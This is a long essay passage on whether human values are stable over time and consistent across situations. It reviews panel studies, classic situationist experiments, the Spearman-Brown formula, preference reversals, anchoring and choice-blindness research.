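Averages change more predictably. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels. One followed 242 people from the peace movement for 18 years, starting at an average age of 28. The other surveyed 7,833 people of roughly the same generation from the general population over 26 years, although most answered only two or three times. Correlations between consecutive surveys ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 among the activists and from 0.32 to 0.72 in the general population, where they mostly rose as people got older.

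In both panels, power and achievement became less important on average, and the group of values that includes tradition, conformity and security became more important. In the general population, the average rating of these values rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 on a four-point scale between the ages of 21 and 45. But participants in that survey were asked how important it was to have a happy relationship and to have children, so some of the rise may reflect people becoming parents. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their average also rose, by about half a point on a nine-point scale.

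The activists' interest in novelty and pleasure fell during their thirties and returned to its old level by their mid-forties. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers and young children left little room for either. Stigler and Becker would have said that the activists' taste for excitement never changed, but excitement was harder to get for a decade. On the summary view, excitement really was less important to them while they had less of it, and the scores fit both accounts.

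Old and young people can also differ because they were born at different times. In the Dutch panel, younger generations valued pleasure more than older ones, but Leijen and colleagues found no change within any generation over the 12 years. They concluded that each generation keeps its initial interest in pleasure as it ages. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, with more people and a different statistical model, found a slight rise in the importance of pleasure. They also attributed most differences between age groups to age, whereas Leijen and colleagues had attributed them to generation. Such disagreements are hard to settle because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so researchers can't separate the effects of age, generation and current events without making an assumption about at least one of them.

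The youngest adults in the Dutch panel changed most. Over 12 years, rank-order stability was 0.34 among people born between 1980 and 1992 and 0.47 among those born between 1946 and 1964. Children change faster still. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) studied 7,126 children and adolescents, in 13 samples from seven cultural groups, to find out which ones would change most. They scored how badly each child's priorities fitted Schwartz's circle. A child who puts both independence and obedience at the top fits badly. The worse the fit at the start, the more a child's values tended to change later, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20. The correlations were 0.29 to 0.40 when the researchers measured fit against the typical pattern in the child's own sample instead of the theoretical circle.

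Daniel and colleagues think that conflicting priorities are hard to live by, so children revise them. If they are right, a person's values behave like parts of one system, as the source view says, and become more stable as they conflict less. But a child who ticks boxes at random will also fit the circle badly and give different answers next time, so carelessness alone could produce the same correlation. The study also included no adults.

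### What people say about risk and what they do

All these panels record what people say about themselves. Research on risk preference, or appetite for risk, also covers what people do. Risk preference is not one of Schwartz's values, but researchers have had much the same argument over whether it is a lasting trait. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

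| Type of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | saying whether you are generally willing to take risks | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | saying how often you drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 |
| Behaviour in a task | pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst | 0.25 |

Part of the gap probably comes from how much of a life each measure covers. A question about risks in general invites people to sum up years of experience, while a balloon game takes a few minutes. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, five separate sessions with a reliability of 0.25 each would have a combined reliability of

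(5 × 0.25) / (1 + 4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.63

which is about as good as asking. It's therefore unfair to conclude from one unsteady task that people have no lasting appetite for risk.

The low agreement between different measures is a bigger problem for the source view. Unreliable measures can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, the highest correlation we could expect between a question and a task is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Poor measurement therefore explains some of the disagreement. Still, Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the measures all capture the same thing, and their results give little support to the idea that a single appetite underlies them.

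They also found that reliability varied widely among reports of what people do. It was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. Smokers mostly go on smoking, partly because of addiction, so their consistency is not good evidence of a lasting love of danger. Habits can keep behaviour very steady even when no value motivates it.

### Twins

Genes stay the same throughout life, so a genetic influence on values would be one reason to expect values to last. Researchers estimate this influence by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In an invented example, identical twins' scores for security correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. The usual estimate of heritability is twice the difference, which here is 40% of the variation in the scores. According to research that Lake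 and colleagues cite, values are about as heritable as personality traits, and some of the same genetic factors influence both.

Heritability doesn't show that a value is fixed, though, since height is highly heritable and children still grow. The overlap between values and traits is also consistent with McCrae and Costa's claim that temperament is what lasts. That claim is compatible with the weaker form of the summary view too.

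### When life changes

Under every view of values, people with steady lives should give steady answers. If little changes around Anna, a summary of her behaviour will stay accurate, her surroundings will keep triggering the same learned parts, and the same people will hold her to the same commitments. The long panels followed people who mostly stayed in one rich, peaceful country, so their results do little to show which view is right.

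But people partly choose their circumstances. Smallenbroek and colleagues mention a study of English police trainees that found signs of this self-selection. If Anna has kept her friends because they are as truthful as she is, her steady surroundings are partly a result of her values, so they can't be the whole explanation for why her values have lasted.

Upheavals are therefore a better test. Suppose many people move to a country with different customs. On the source view, their scores before and after the move should correlate about as well as those of neighbours who stayed. If the scores instead summarize how people live, the correlation should be clearly lower among those who moved, because their lives have changed more. This prediction is somewhat imprecise, since migrants take their habits, their memories and often their families with them. A war or an economic collapse is a better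 test than voluntary migration, because people who choose to emigrate may pick a country that suits them.

In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after an event or a period of time. They report each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An increase of 0.2 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the original group, and an increase of 0.9 to about the 82nd.

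| What happened | Change in tradition, conformity and security | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 | 3 |
| Economic upheaval | 0.79 | 2 |
| Passing of time alone | 0.46 | 7 |
| Education | 0.32 | 9 |
| Emigration | 0.22 | 4 |

The figure for emigration was small, at about 0.2 in all three groups of values that Pop and David could test. In each group, it was lower than the figure for studies in which researchers only let time pass. Taken at face value, this favours the source view, because people who had moved to another country seemed to change their values no more than anyone else.

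But it would be a mistake to rely on these numbers. Pop and David didn't predict a direction for any of the changes, and all their averages are positive, even for values on opposite sides of the circle, which should move in opposite directions. The figures therefore seem to measure the size of each change regardless of direction. Random ups and downs would then count as change, which may explain why the average for time alone is so high. The studies' results also varied so much that Pop and David thought a single overall figure would mean little.

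The results for war and economic upheaval are large enough to take more seriously, although they come from only five samples in total. Pop and David think that people who have been through a war learn to appreciate security because they have had to live without it. If so, their values changed, and anyone who holds the source view has to accept that an inner source can change a lot in a short time. But perhaps these people had always cared about security and rated it lower in peacetime because they took it for granted. In that case only their awareness of the value changed, but their questionnaire scores would be the same as if the value itself had changed.

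Changes in the average also don't show whether people kept their rank relative to one another. If they did, this would contradict only the source view's claim that the level stays fixed. To test the rest of the view, researchers would need to compare how strongly earlier and later scores correlate among people who went through an upheaval and among similar people who didn't. Following some migrants back home would also help. If their old priorities returned within months, that would suggest that the home setting had been maintaining those priorities, or that it triggers learned tendencies that had lasted unused. If the priorities they formed abroad lasted after they returned, neither setting could easily explain it.

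## Do values carry over from one situation to another?

Anna could rank honesty first every year for thirty years and still flatter every client, so consistent rankings don't show that a value guides people across situations. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, Kesberg and Keller (2018) explain that if values do guide people this way, someone who values protecting nature should act accordingly, at least to some extent, at home, in public and at work. Similarly, people who are more honest than others in shops should tend to be more honest than others in showrooms.

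### Schoolchildren and cheating

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children reported their own results in athletic contests and marked their own test papers, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. The children also had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do without peeping.

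In 1928, Hartshorne and May published the results of honesty tests they had given to children. The average correlation between one test and another was only about 0.23, so a child who cheated in class might well be truthful about athletics. Children were much more consistent when the temptation was nearly identical. Copying from an answer key correlated at almost 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test about six months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn honesty as a set of specific habits and have no general trait of honesty.

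Unreliable tests explain some of the low figure, but probably not most of it. If every test had been as repeatable as the one with the answer key, correcting for error would raise the figure from 0.23 to only about 0.29. Other tests were less repeatable, so the true figure may be higher. Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests in 1963 and found that a single dimension accounted for over a third of their variation.

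Some honesty therefore carried over, but much of it depended on the temptation. This fits the view that values are many learned parts better than the view that a single source determines everything a person does. A milder source view is still possible, because the tests set honesty against different desires. A child who copies answers may want good marks more than she wants to be honest, but not care about her score at chin-ups.

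### Hurry and obedience

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who presumably cared about helping others, to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare and others that they were already late. Of the unhurried students, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of the most hurried. Some students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, the traveller in the Bible who stops for an injured stranger. They helped more often than the rest (53% against 29%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Students' answers to questions about their religion didn't predict who stopped.

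The study had only 40 students, so those percentages represent 5 of 8 unhurried students and 1 of 10 hurried ones. In a group this small, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, so the study is weak evidence that the students' values made no difference. The questionnaires also asked what religion meant to the students, not how much they valued helping strangers. Darley and Batson thought some hurried students were torn because somebody was waiting for them and relying on them, so a student who hurried past may have been acting on one value at the expense of another.

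In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) went on to the highest level, 450 volts. Only 40% did so when the man was in the same room, and about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Gina Perry and colleagues, who examined Milgram's archive decades later, found that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. Still, when Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009, ending it at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue.

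Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and protested while they obeyed. A record of which switches they pressed would leave out this distress. The distress is easier to explain if they held a standard they were failing to meet, which supports the commitment view and the source view's claim that a value can be present but outweighed.

These experiments show that circumstances can greatly change what people do on average. But each person faced only one version of the situation, so the experiments don't show that people's order from most to least obedient changes between versions. Suppose that 65 of 100 volunteers would obey with the victim out of sight, and that 40 of those 65 would still obey with him in the room. Bringing him into the room would change what 25 people do, but the order could be the same in both versions.

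Two other famous studies are much less trustworthy. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison and attributed the guards' cruelty to their role. Thibault Le Texier's archival research, published in 2019, showed that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners, so the experiment can't show that the role alone overcame their values. In a 1972 study, nearly everyone who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, and almost nobody else did. Later attempts to repeat the study found no such effect. Arguments from small changes in the situation, such as Turchin's, should not rely on either study.

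### How much is 0.3?

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on whether personality traits predict behaviour. He found that the correlation between a trait score and what people did in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.3. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett defended a similar limit in *The Person and the Situation* (1991). They argued that people attribute behaviour to character when circumstances explain most of it.

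A correlation of 0.3 can reflect a difference large enough to matter to a shopkeeper, even though it accounts for only 9% of the variation. Suppose half of all customers return excess change, and we use a questionnaire to divide all the customers into a more honest half and a less honest half. If the correlation between being in the more honest half and returning the change is 0.3, then 65% of the more honest half return it, compared with 35% of the less honest half.

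In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the famous effects of situations into correlations, the scale used for traits. Ignoring sign, the correlations were 0.39 for hurry in the seminary study, 0.42 for the victim's distance and 0.36 for the experimenter's distance in Milgram's work, and 0.36 for payment in Festinger and Carlsmith's dull-task experiment. Each feature of the situation therefore accounted for between 13% and 18% of the variation, which isn't far above what Mischel allowed for traits. Situations can seem much more powerful than traits if their effects are reported as the percentage of people who acted a certain way, while the effects of traits are reported as shares of variance.

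The comparison doesn't settle which matters more, because the size of a situation's effect depends on which situations the researcher compares. A fire alarm would have produced a bigger effect than a few minutes' delay. Ross and Nisbett also replied, with good reason, that people expect far more consistency than they get. When Ziva Kunda and Nisbett asked people how well one honest act predicts another, their guesses implied a correlation of around 0.8. Anna's friends are right to treat her honesty in shops as some evidence that she is honest with clients, but if they assume that she is, they are probably overconfident.

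### Averages over many acts

Seymour Epstein thought Mischel's critique relied too much on single acts. In 1979 he reported studies in which people recorded their feelings and behaviour daily. One day was usually a poor guide to another, but averages over a couple of weeks were often highly correlated with averages over other days. Similarly, one of Hartshorne and May's tests of helpfulness correlated with another at only about 0.2, but five tests together correlated at about 0.6 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

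To see why averaging helps, suppose each act reflects a person's general honesty plus influences peculiar to the occasion. If any two acts correlate at r, general honesty accounts for a share r of the variation in single acts, and the occasion accounts for the other 1 − r. In an average of k acts, the peculiar influences partly cancel, so their contribution shrinks to (1 − r)/k, while the contribution of general honesty stays at r. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

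r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With a single-act correlation of 0.2 and averages of 25 acts, it gives

(25 × 0.2) / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 5 / 5.8 ≈ 0.86

The same assumptions also tell us how well an average predicts one new act.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
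| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Epstein and Mischel can therefore both be right. Someone who has watched Anna on a hundred occasions can predict fairly precisely how honest she will be on average over the next hundred, but only modestly well what she will do on any one of them.

However, the formula assumes that every pair of acts is equally correlated, whether both happen in shops or one happens in a showroom. If acts instead correlated at 0.4 within each setting and at 0.1 between settings, averages of 25 acts in shops would correlate at 0.94 with other such averages in shops, but at only 0.24 with averages in showrooms. Even an infinite number of observations would raise the second figure only to 0.25, because averaging removes the noise that hides carry-over between settings but doesn't increase the carry-over itself.

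Mischel and Philip Peake found roughly this pattern in 1982. They observed how conscientious 63 college students were about things like attending lectures and handing in work on time. Averaged over repeated occasions, the same behaviour at different times correlated at about 0.65, but different behaviours correlated at only about 0.13. Critics objected that some of the behaviours had little to do with one another. The objection is reasonable, but it means that anyone who claims a value carries over has to say beforehand which behaviours express it.

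High correlations between averages are good evidence against the stronger summary view, on which people just respond to each moment. But they don't favour the source view over the weaker summary view, because an average of what someone has done is itself a summary, and stable habits can make it accurate.

### A trait as a range of moments

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. In his studies, people reported several times a day on their recent behaviour, such as how talkative or hard-working they had just been. A typical person's behaviour varied widely within a couple of weeks, so even a quiet person was sometimes very talkative. But each person's average stayed much the same from one week to the next. Two people's averages can differ consistently even though their ranges overlap almost completely.

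*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that 18% to 33% of the variation in personality states is between people, and the rest is within the same person at different moments. We should therefore expect a correlation of roughly 0.18 to 0.33 between two randomly chosen moments in one person's life, which agrees well with the old figures of 0.2 and 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two averages of 49 moments each (seven a day for a week) would correlate at between 0.91 and 0.96.

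Fleeson's distribution describes behaviour but doesn't explain why the centre stays stable. An inner source could keep it stable, but so could an unchanging weekly routine.

Some of what varies between moments also comes from how people perceive their circumstances. In the same traffic jam, one driver may feel trapped while another enjoys the music. Bauditz and colleagues put 189 people through standardized online group sessions. Everyone faced much the same circumstances, but people's states still varied with how they perceived them. The researchers also studied 1,596 people in everyday life, where some of these links between perceptions and states became stronger, weaker or even reversed depending on the company, place or activity.

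Values might therefore carry over by shaping which situations people enter and how they see them. Kesberg and Keller looked for this by having 238 Americans and Germans reconstruct their experiences of everyday situations. People who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and people who valued benevolence or universalism reported fewer. But the researchers found no clear pattern across values and couldn't tell whether people who valued power met more deceivers or were just more suspicious.

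Mischel later argued that people can be consistent in a more specific way. At a summer camp, he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright found that each child reacted to particular situations in fairly stable ways. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, yet one might regularly lash out when other children teased him but not when an adult warned him, while the other did the reverse. "Anna is honest except with clients" describes a similar pattern. The three-part model of Anna predicts this pattern, and the sentence is also a good summary of what she does.

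### A week of values

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, used Fleeson's approach to study values. They sent phone prompts to 374 people in Poland, mostly young women, seven times a day for a week. Participants wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how important nine goals had been to them during the activity. The goals included enjoying themselves, avoiding danger, doing what someone else expected and helping people they cared about, but honesty was not among them. Altogether, participants reported 13,873 activities, about 37 each.

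Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, reports that these value states varied more within people than between them, so the between-person share was under half. In Smallenbroek and Stanciu's Dutch panel, which used questionnaires about general priorities, that share was between 45% and 59% over 11 years. General questions probably produce more consistent answers because people average across situations themselves when they respond.

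The values that mattered most during everyday activities often differed from the ones people ranked highest in general. Skimina and colleagues concluded that a value's importance in the moment depends more on the situation than on a person's general priorities. This counts against a strong version of the source view, in which one fixed ranking governs every choice.

This is less of a problem for Schwartz, who says that a value guides action only when the situation makes it relevant. People have no chance to help a stranger during most of a normal week. Someone who cares deeply about strangers can truthfully answer that helping them was unimportant while she was washing her hair. A fairer test would include only moments when a stranger needed something, and measure whether people who generally value strangers' welfare gave it more weight than other people did.

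Activities can also bring values to mind. Skimina found that people who valued tradition took part in religious practices more often, while people who valued caring for those close to them did not. But during those practices, people rated caring as more important than they did at other times, perhaps because they were praying for their families. Taking part probably made caring feel more important, rather than the other way around. This is evidence against assuming that the values that become more important to people during an activity are always their motives for doing it.

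### How well values predict behaviour

Lee, Bardi and colleagues write in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that research has usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. Voting is a useful case because people vote in private and can choose a party that suits them. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen studied 20,464 people in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*. Values shared 8% of their variance with how socially liberal or traditional the chosen party was, and 4% with its position on economic questions. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.28 and 0.20, close to Mischel's limit.

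Some values predict conduct better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (*Values and Behavior*, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behavior; hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related; and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related. Anna's high regard for honesty, which belongs to benevolence, may therefore predict her conduct poorly. Social pressure is again a likely reason for the weak relations, because people who don't care about being polite or dependable still have to behave much like people who do.

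Researchers can get stronger correlations by choosing behaviour that obviously expresses a value, such as celebrating religious holidays for tradition. But Skimina warns that a disposition inferred from a behaviour can't explain that behaviour. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* avoids much of this problem by using a ready-made list of 209 everyday activities. 703 people rated how often they had done each activity in the past year. Most of the correlations were weak. Valuing tradition correlated at 0.33 with going to religious services, and valuing independent thought at 0.32 with buying books. Giving money to charity had almost no correlation with valuing the welfare of all people (0.05) or of those close to oneself (−0.01).

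A weak correlation between a value and a behavior doesn't prove that values had no influence. Some people may give to charity out of concern for others, and some to display their wealth. These motives are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so their correlations with giving could cancel out even if every donor acted on a value. A defender of the source view can fairly make this point, but would need independent evidence of each donor's motive to show that this happened.

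Combining the ten activities most closely related to each value gave correlations of 0.25 to 0.45. These are inflated because the researchers used the same people to choose the activities and to calculate the correlations. Even if a value were unrelated to all 209 activities, and the activities were unrelated to one another, combining the best ten would give a correlation of roughly 0.28 by chance. The correlations of 0.45 for tradition and independent thought are well above that, but the correlation of 0.25 for tolerance is not.

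In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) studied between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults and found that highly important values correlated more closely than less important ones with behaviour one and two years later. For tradition, the correlation with behaviour a year later was 0.63 at high importance and 0.22 at low importance. After two years the gap was slightly wider, at 0.66 and 0.20.

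As with stability, the scale may explain part of the gap. But if the gap is mostly real, the source view could be right about the few values that matter most to a person, while her low scores on the rest summarise whatever she happens to do. A value can also last for two years without carrying over to other situations. Much of the behaviour that expresses tradition may belong to one setting, such as a church where people meet every week and notice who is missing. A commitment that other members help to maintain would produce the same figures, and so would a learned role that the building triggers each Sunday.

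### Relying on people's own reports

Most of the evidence linking values to behaviour comes from people describing themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as traditional may remember more of her visits to church, or count a wedding as one. In the study of 209 activities, the researchers asked about behaviour and values about two weeks apart. The gap makes it harder for people to match their answers deliberately, but it doesn't stop them from remembering their behaviour in a flattering way. The money-sharing game that Schwartz describes is an exception, because the players' choices affected real money, but a single game can't show whether values carry over from one situation to another.

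The difficulty is greater for value states, because the same person reports the activity and its importance within a minute or so. As Bem's self-perception theory would predict, a woman who has just written "helping my sister move" is likely to say that helping people she cares about was important, whether or not that was why she went.

Skimina and colleagues found that value states formed Schwartz's circle during voluntary activities but not during imposed ones. Bem's theory predicts this difference too, so the finding doesn't show that values guided the voluntary choices. People who know that someone else made them do something have little reason to conclude that they valued it, just as the students who received $20 had little reason to conclude that they had enjoyed the dull tasks. The finding is harder to explain if people infer their values from whatever they do, chosen or not. We might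 then expect the circle in both cases, because obeying and defying an order are just as incompatible at work as at home.

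## Are values there before we are asked about them?

The source view says that values come before the acts they explain. If a woman decides that helping people matters to her because she has just helped her sister move, that value can't have caused her to help. The source view is hard to test because researchers usually learn about a value by asking, and the question itself may produce the answer. Psychologists have therefore asked for the same preference in two different ways, or secretly altered people's answers, to see whether a stable preference underlies them. Most of these experiments test preferences between particular options, such as bets or jams, so applying them to values such as honesty requires further argument.

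### Two bets

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences between bets could depend on how they expressed them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

- The safe bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- The long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

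On average, the two bets pay almost exactly the same:

Safe bet: (35 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 36 ≈ $3.86

Long shot: (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 ≈ $3.85

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, but ask a higher price for the long shot when they have to sell both. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern was much rarer. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, with their own money at stake. Grether and Plott suspected that careless experiments caused the reversals, but their own volunteers reversed their preferences too.

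These reversals can cost people money. Suppose Anna thinks the long shot is worth $6 and the safe bet $3.70, but would rather have the safe bet. A trader could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.70. She would be $2.30 poorer and own neither bet.

The usual explanation is that each question draws attention to a different feature. When people set a price, they start from the $16 prize because it is also an amount of money, and they don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ranking of such options in memory and instead construct a preference when asked, using whatever method the question suggests. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this theory to the view of an umpire in an old baseball joke, who says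 pitches are nothing until he calls them.

The reversals don't prove that people have no values until they are asked. People may have a real ranking that their choices reveal fairly well and the prices they state distort. The two bets are also worth nearly the same, so a slight distortion is enough to change their order. Plott later proposed that people discover consistent preferences through practice, and in some experiments, people whose reversals cost them money soon stopped making them. But they may have learned to be consistent from their losses without discovering anything they had preferred all along.

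### A price from a random number

In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then gave the most they would pay. Those with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a less desirable trackball. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because an irrelevant number affected how much the students offered overall, but the differences between their offers for different products remained sensible.

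*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes similar results with pain. People consistently pay more to avoid a worse pain, but the amount they will pay to avoid a given pain varies widely with the money they have in hand and the other pains on offer. If values worked this way, Anna might always put honesty above politeness, while how much commission she would give up to be honest depended on the first figure anyone mentioned. This wouldn't trouble Schwartz much, since his theory is about the order of a person's values, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to know how much of one value a person would trade for another.

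Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had little effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods or accept for lottery tickets. In a 2014 paper, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect, which chance could explain. Irrelevant numbers probably do sway some prices, but the 3.5-fold difference in the keyboard figures is a poor guide to how much. Johansson and colleagues also concede that the effect might have disappeared if people had cared more about the goods to begin with.

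### Defending a choice they didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, they handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% were still undetected after the experiment had ended. Many people gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. One participant said he liked the earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

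The researchers named this choice blindness. At a supermarket stand, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite and then tried it again, unaware that the researchers had switched the jars. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they missed more than half.

Moral opinions are closer to values. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people rated their agreement with moral principles or with statements about current controversies. When they turned the page, a slip of paper came away, leaving two of their original ratings beside statements with the opposite meaning. Participants failed to detect most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

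These figures also suggest that some people were much harder to fool than others. If everyone had the same chance of noticing each reversal, and that chance was below a half, fewer than a quarter would have noticed both, but 31% did. Some participants may have had firmer opinions or better memories, or noticing one reversal may have led them to look for the other.

The altered answers can also have lasting effects. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people mark their agreement with political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. One group only read out their supposed answers, while the other also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. A week later, the attitudes of both groups were still shifted towards the false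 answers, much more so among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

*I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which many participants accepted and justified reversed versions of their own answers to religious questions, such as whether there is life after death. Their religious attitudes then moved in the direction of the reversal by more than one standard deviation, enough to take an average person past 84% of the original group. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the changes. But atheists may be just as sure of their opinions as believers, so strong conviction may still offer some protection.

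### Mistaken or persuaded?

Choice blindness is usually taken to show that people are wrong about what they chose, but it may also be that their preference has changed. Suppose a participant picks the first of two faces, is handed the second as if she had chosen it, and explains what she likes about it. By the time she has finished, she may prefer the second face. Her explanation would be a true report of a new preference, and her only mistake would be to think she had held it from the start.

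This reading predicts that she will pick the second face if she sees the pair again. Johansson and colleagues tested this by showing people the same pairs twice. Without a swap, people chose the same face both times in 93% of cases. After a swap, they did so in only 56%. The swaps therefore changed many later choices. But people still returned to their original choice more than half the time, and in those cases something from before the swap probably survived it.

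Neither reading applies if people notice the swap but say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests this possibility with 64 people in two experiments, one using colour photographs and the other black-and-white faces. A computer showed each person the wrong picture in eight of 30 rounds. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

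| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps people picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unmentioned swaps people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs people picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

When the pictures were colour photographs, people rarely failed to notice a swap. Ten people never mentioned one during the experiment, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. So people who fluently defend the wrong picture may still remember the one they chose.

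The evidence is weaker for faces, which are harder to remember. People later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had mentioned aloud, so the sheet missed many swaps they had certainly noticed. We can correct for this by assuming that people remembered the swaps they silently noticed equally well. If *n* is the share of unmentioned swaps that people noticed, then

0.53*n* + 0.09(1 − *n*) = 0.29

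This makes *n* a little under a half. Silent noticing was probably common even with faces, but many swaps seem to have gone unnoticed.

Participants' pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary round, whether or not they mentioned the swap, which suggests surprise. However, this experiment had more swaps than the 2005 study and no card trick, so people had more chances to become suspicious. Silent noticing also doesn't easily explain why political attitudes were still different a week later. People who had played along would have had little reason to keep the opinion falsely attributed to them, unless arguing for it had persuaded them.

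### Liking what we have chosen

Johansson's participants came to prefer faces they only thought they had chosen. Psychologists have believed since the 1950s that real choices have a similar effect. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, they do this to reduce the discomfort of having given up something attractive. Bem could say that people conclude from their choice that they must like the item.

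Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the ratings would move apart even if choosing had no effect. Suppose Anna's true liking for one poster is 6.5 out of 10 and for another is 7.5, but on a hasty first attempt she gives both a 7. If she is offered one of them, she will probably take the second. If she then rates them again without bias, her ratings will on average be 6.5 and 7.5. The gap between her ratings will have grown from 0 to an average of 1, even though her liking for each poster has stayed the same.

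A rating is generally the person's true liking plus some error, so a person can give two items the same rating while liking one more. Researchers select pairs with equal first ratings. On average, the gap between the second ratings equals the difference in true liking, which tends to favour the chosen item because people usually choose what they like more. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose tastes never changed and obtained the pattern that dissonance theory predicts.

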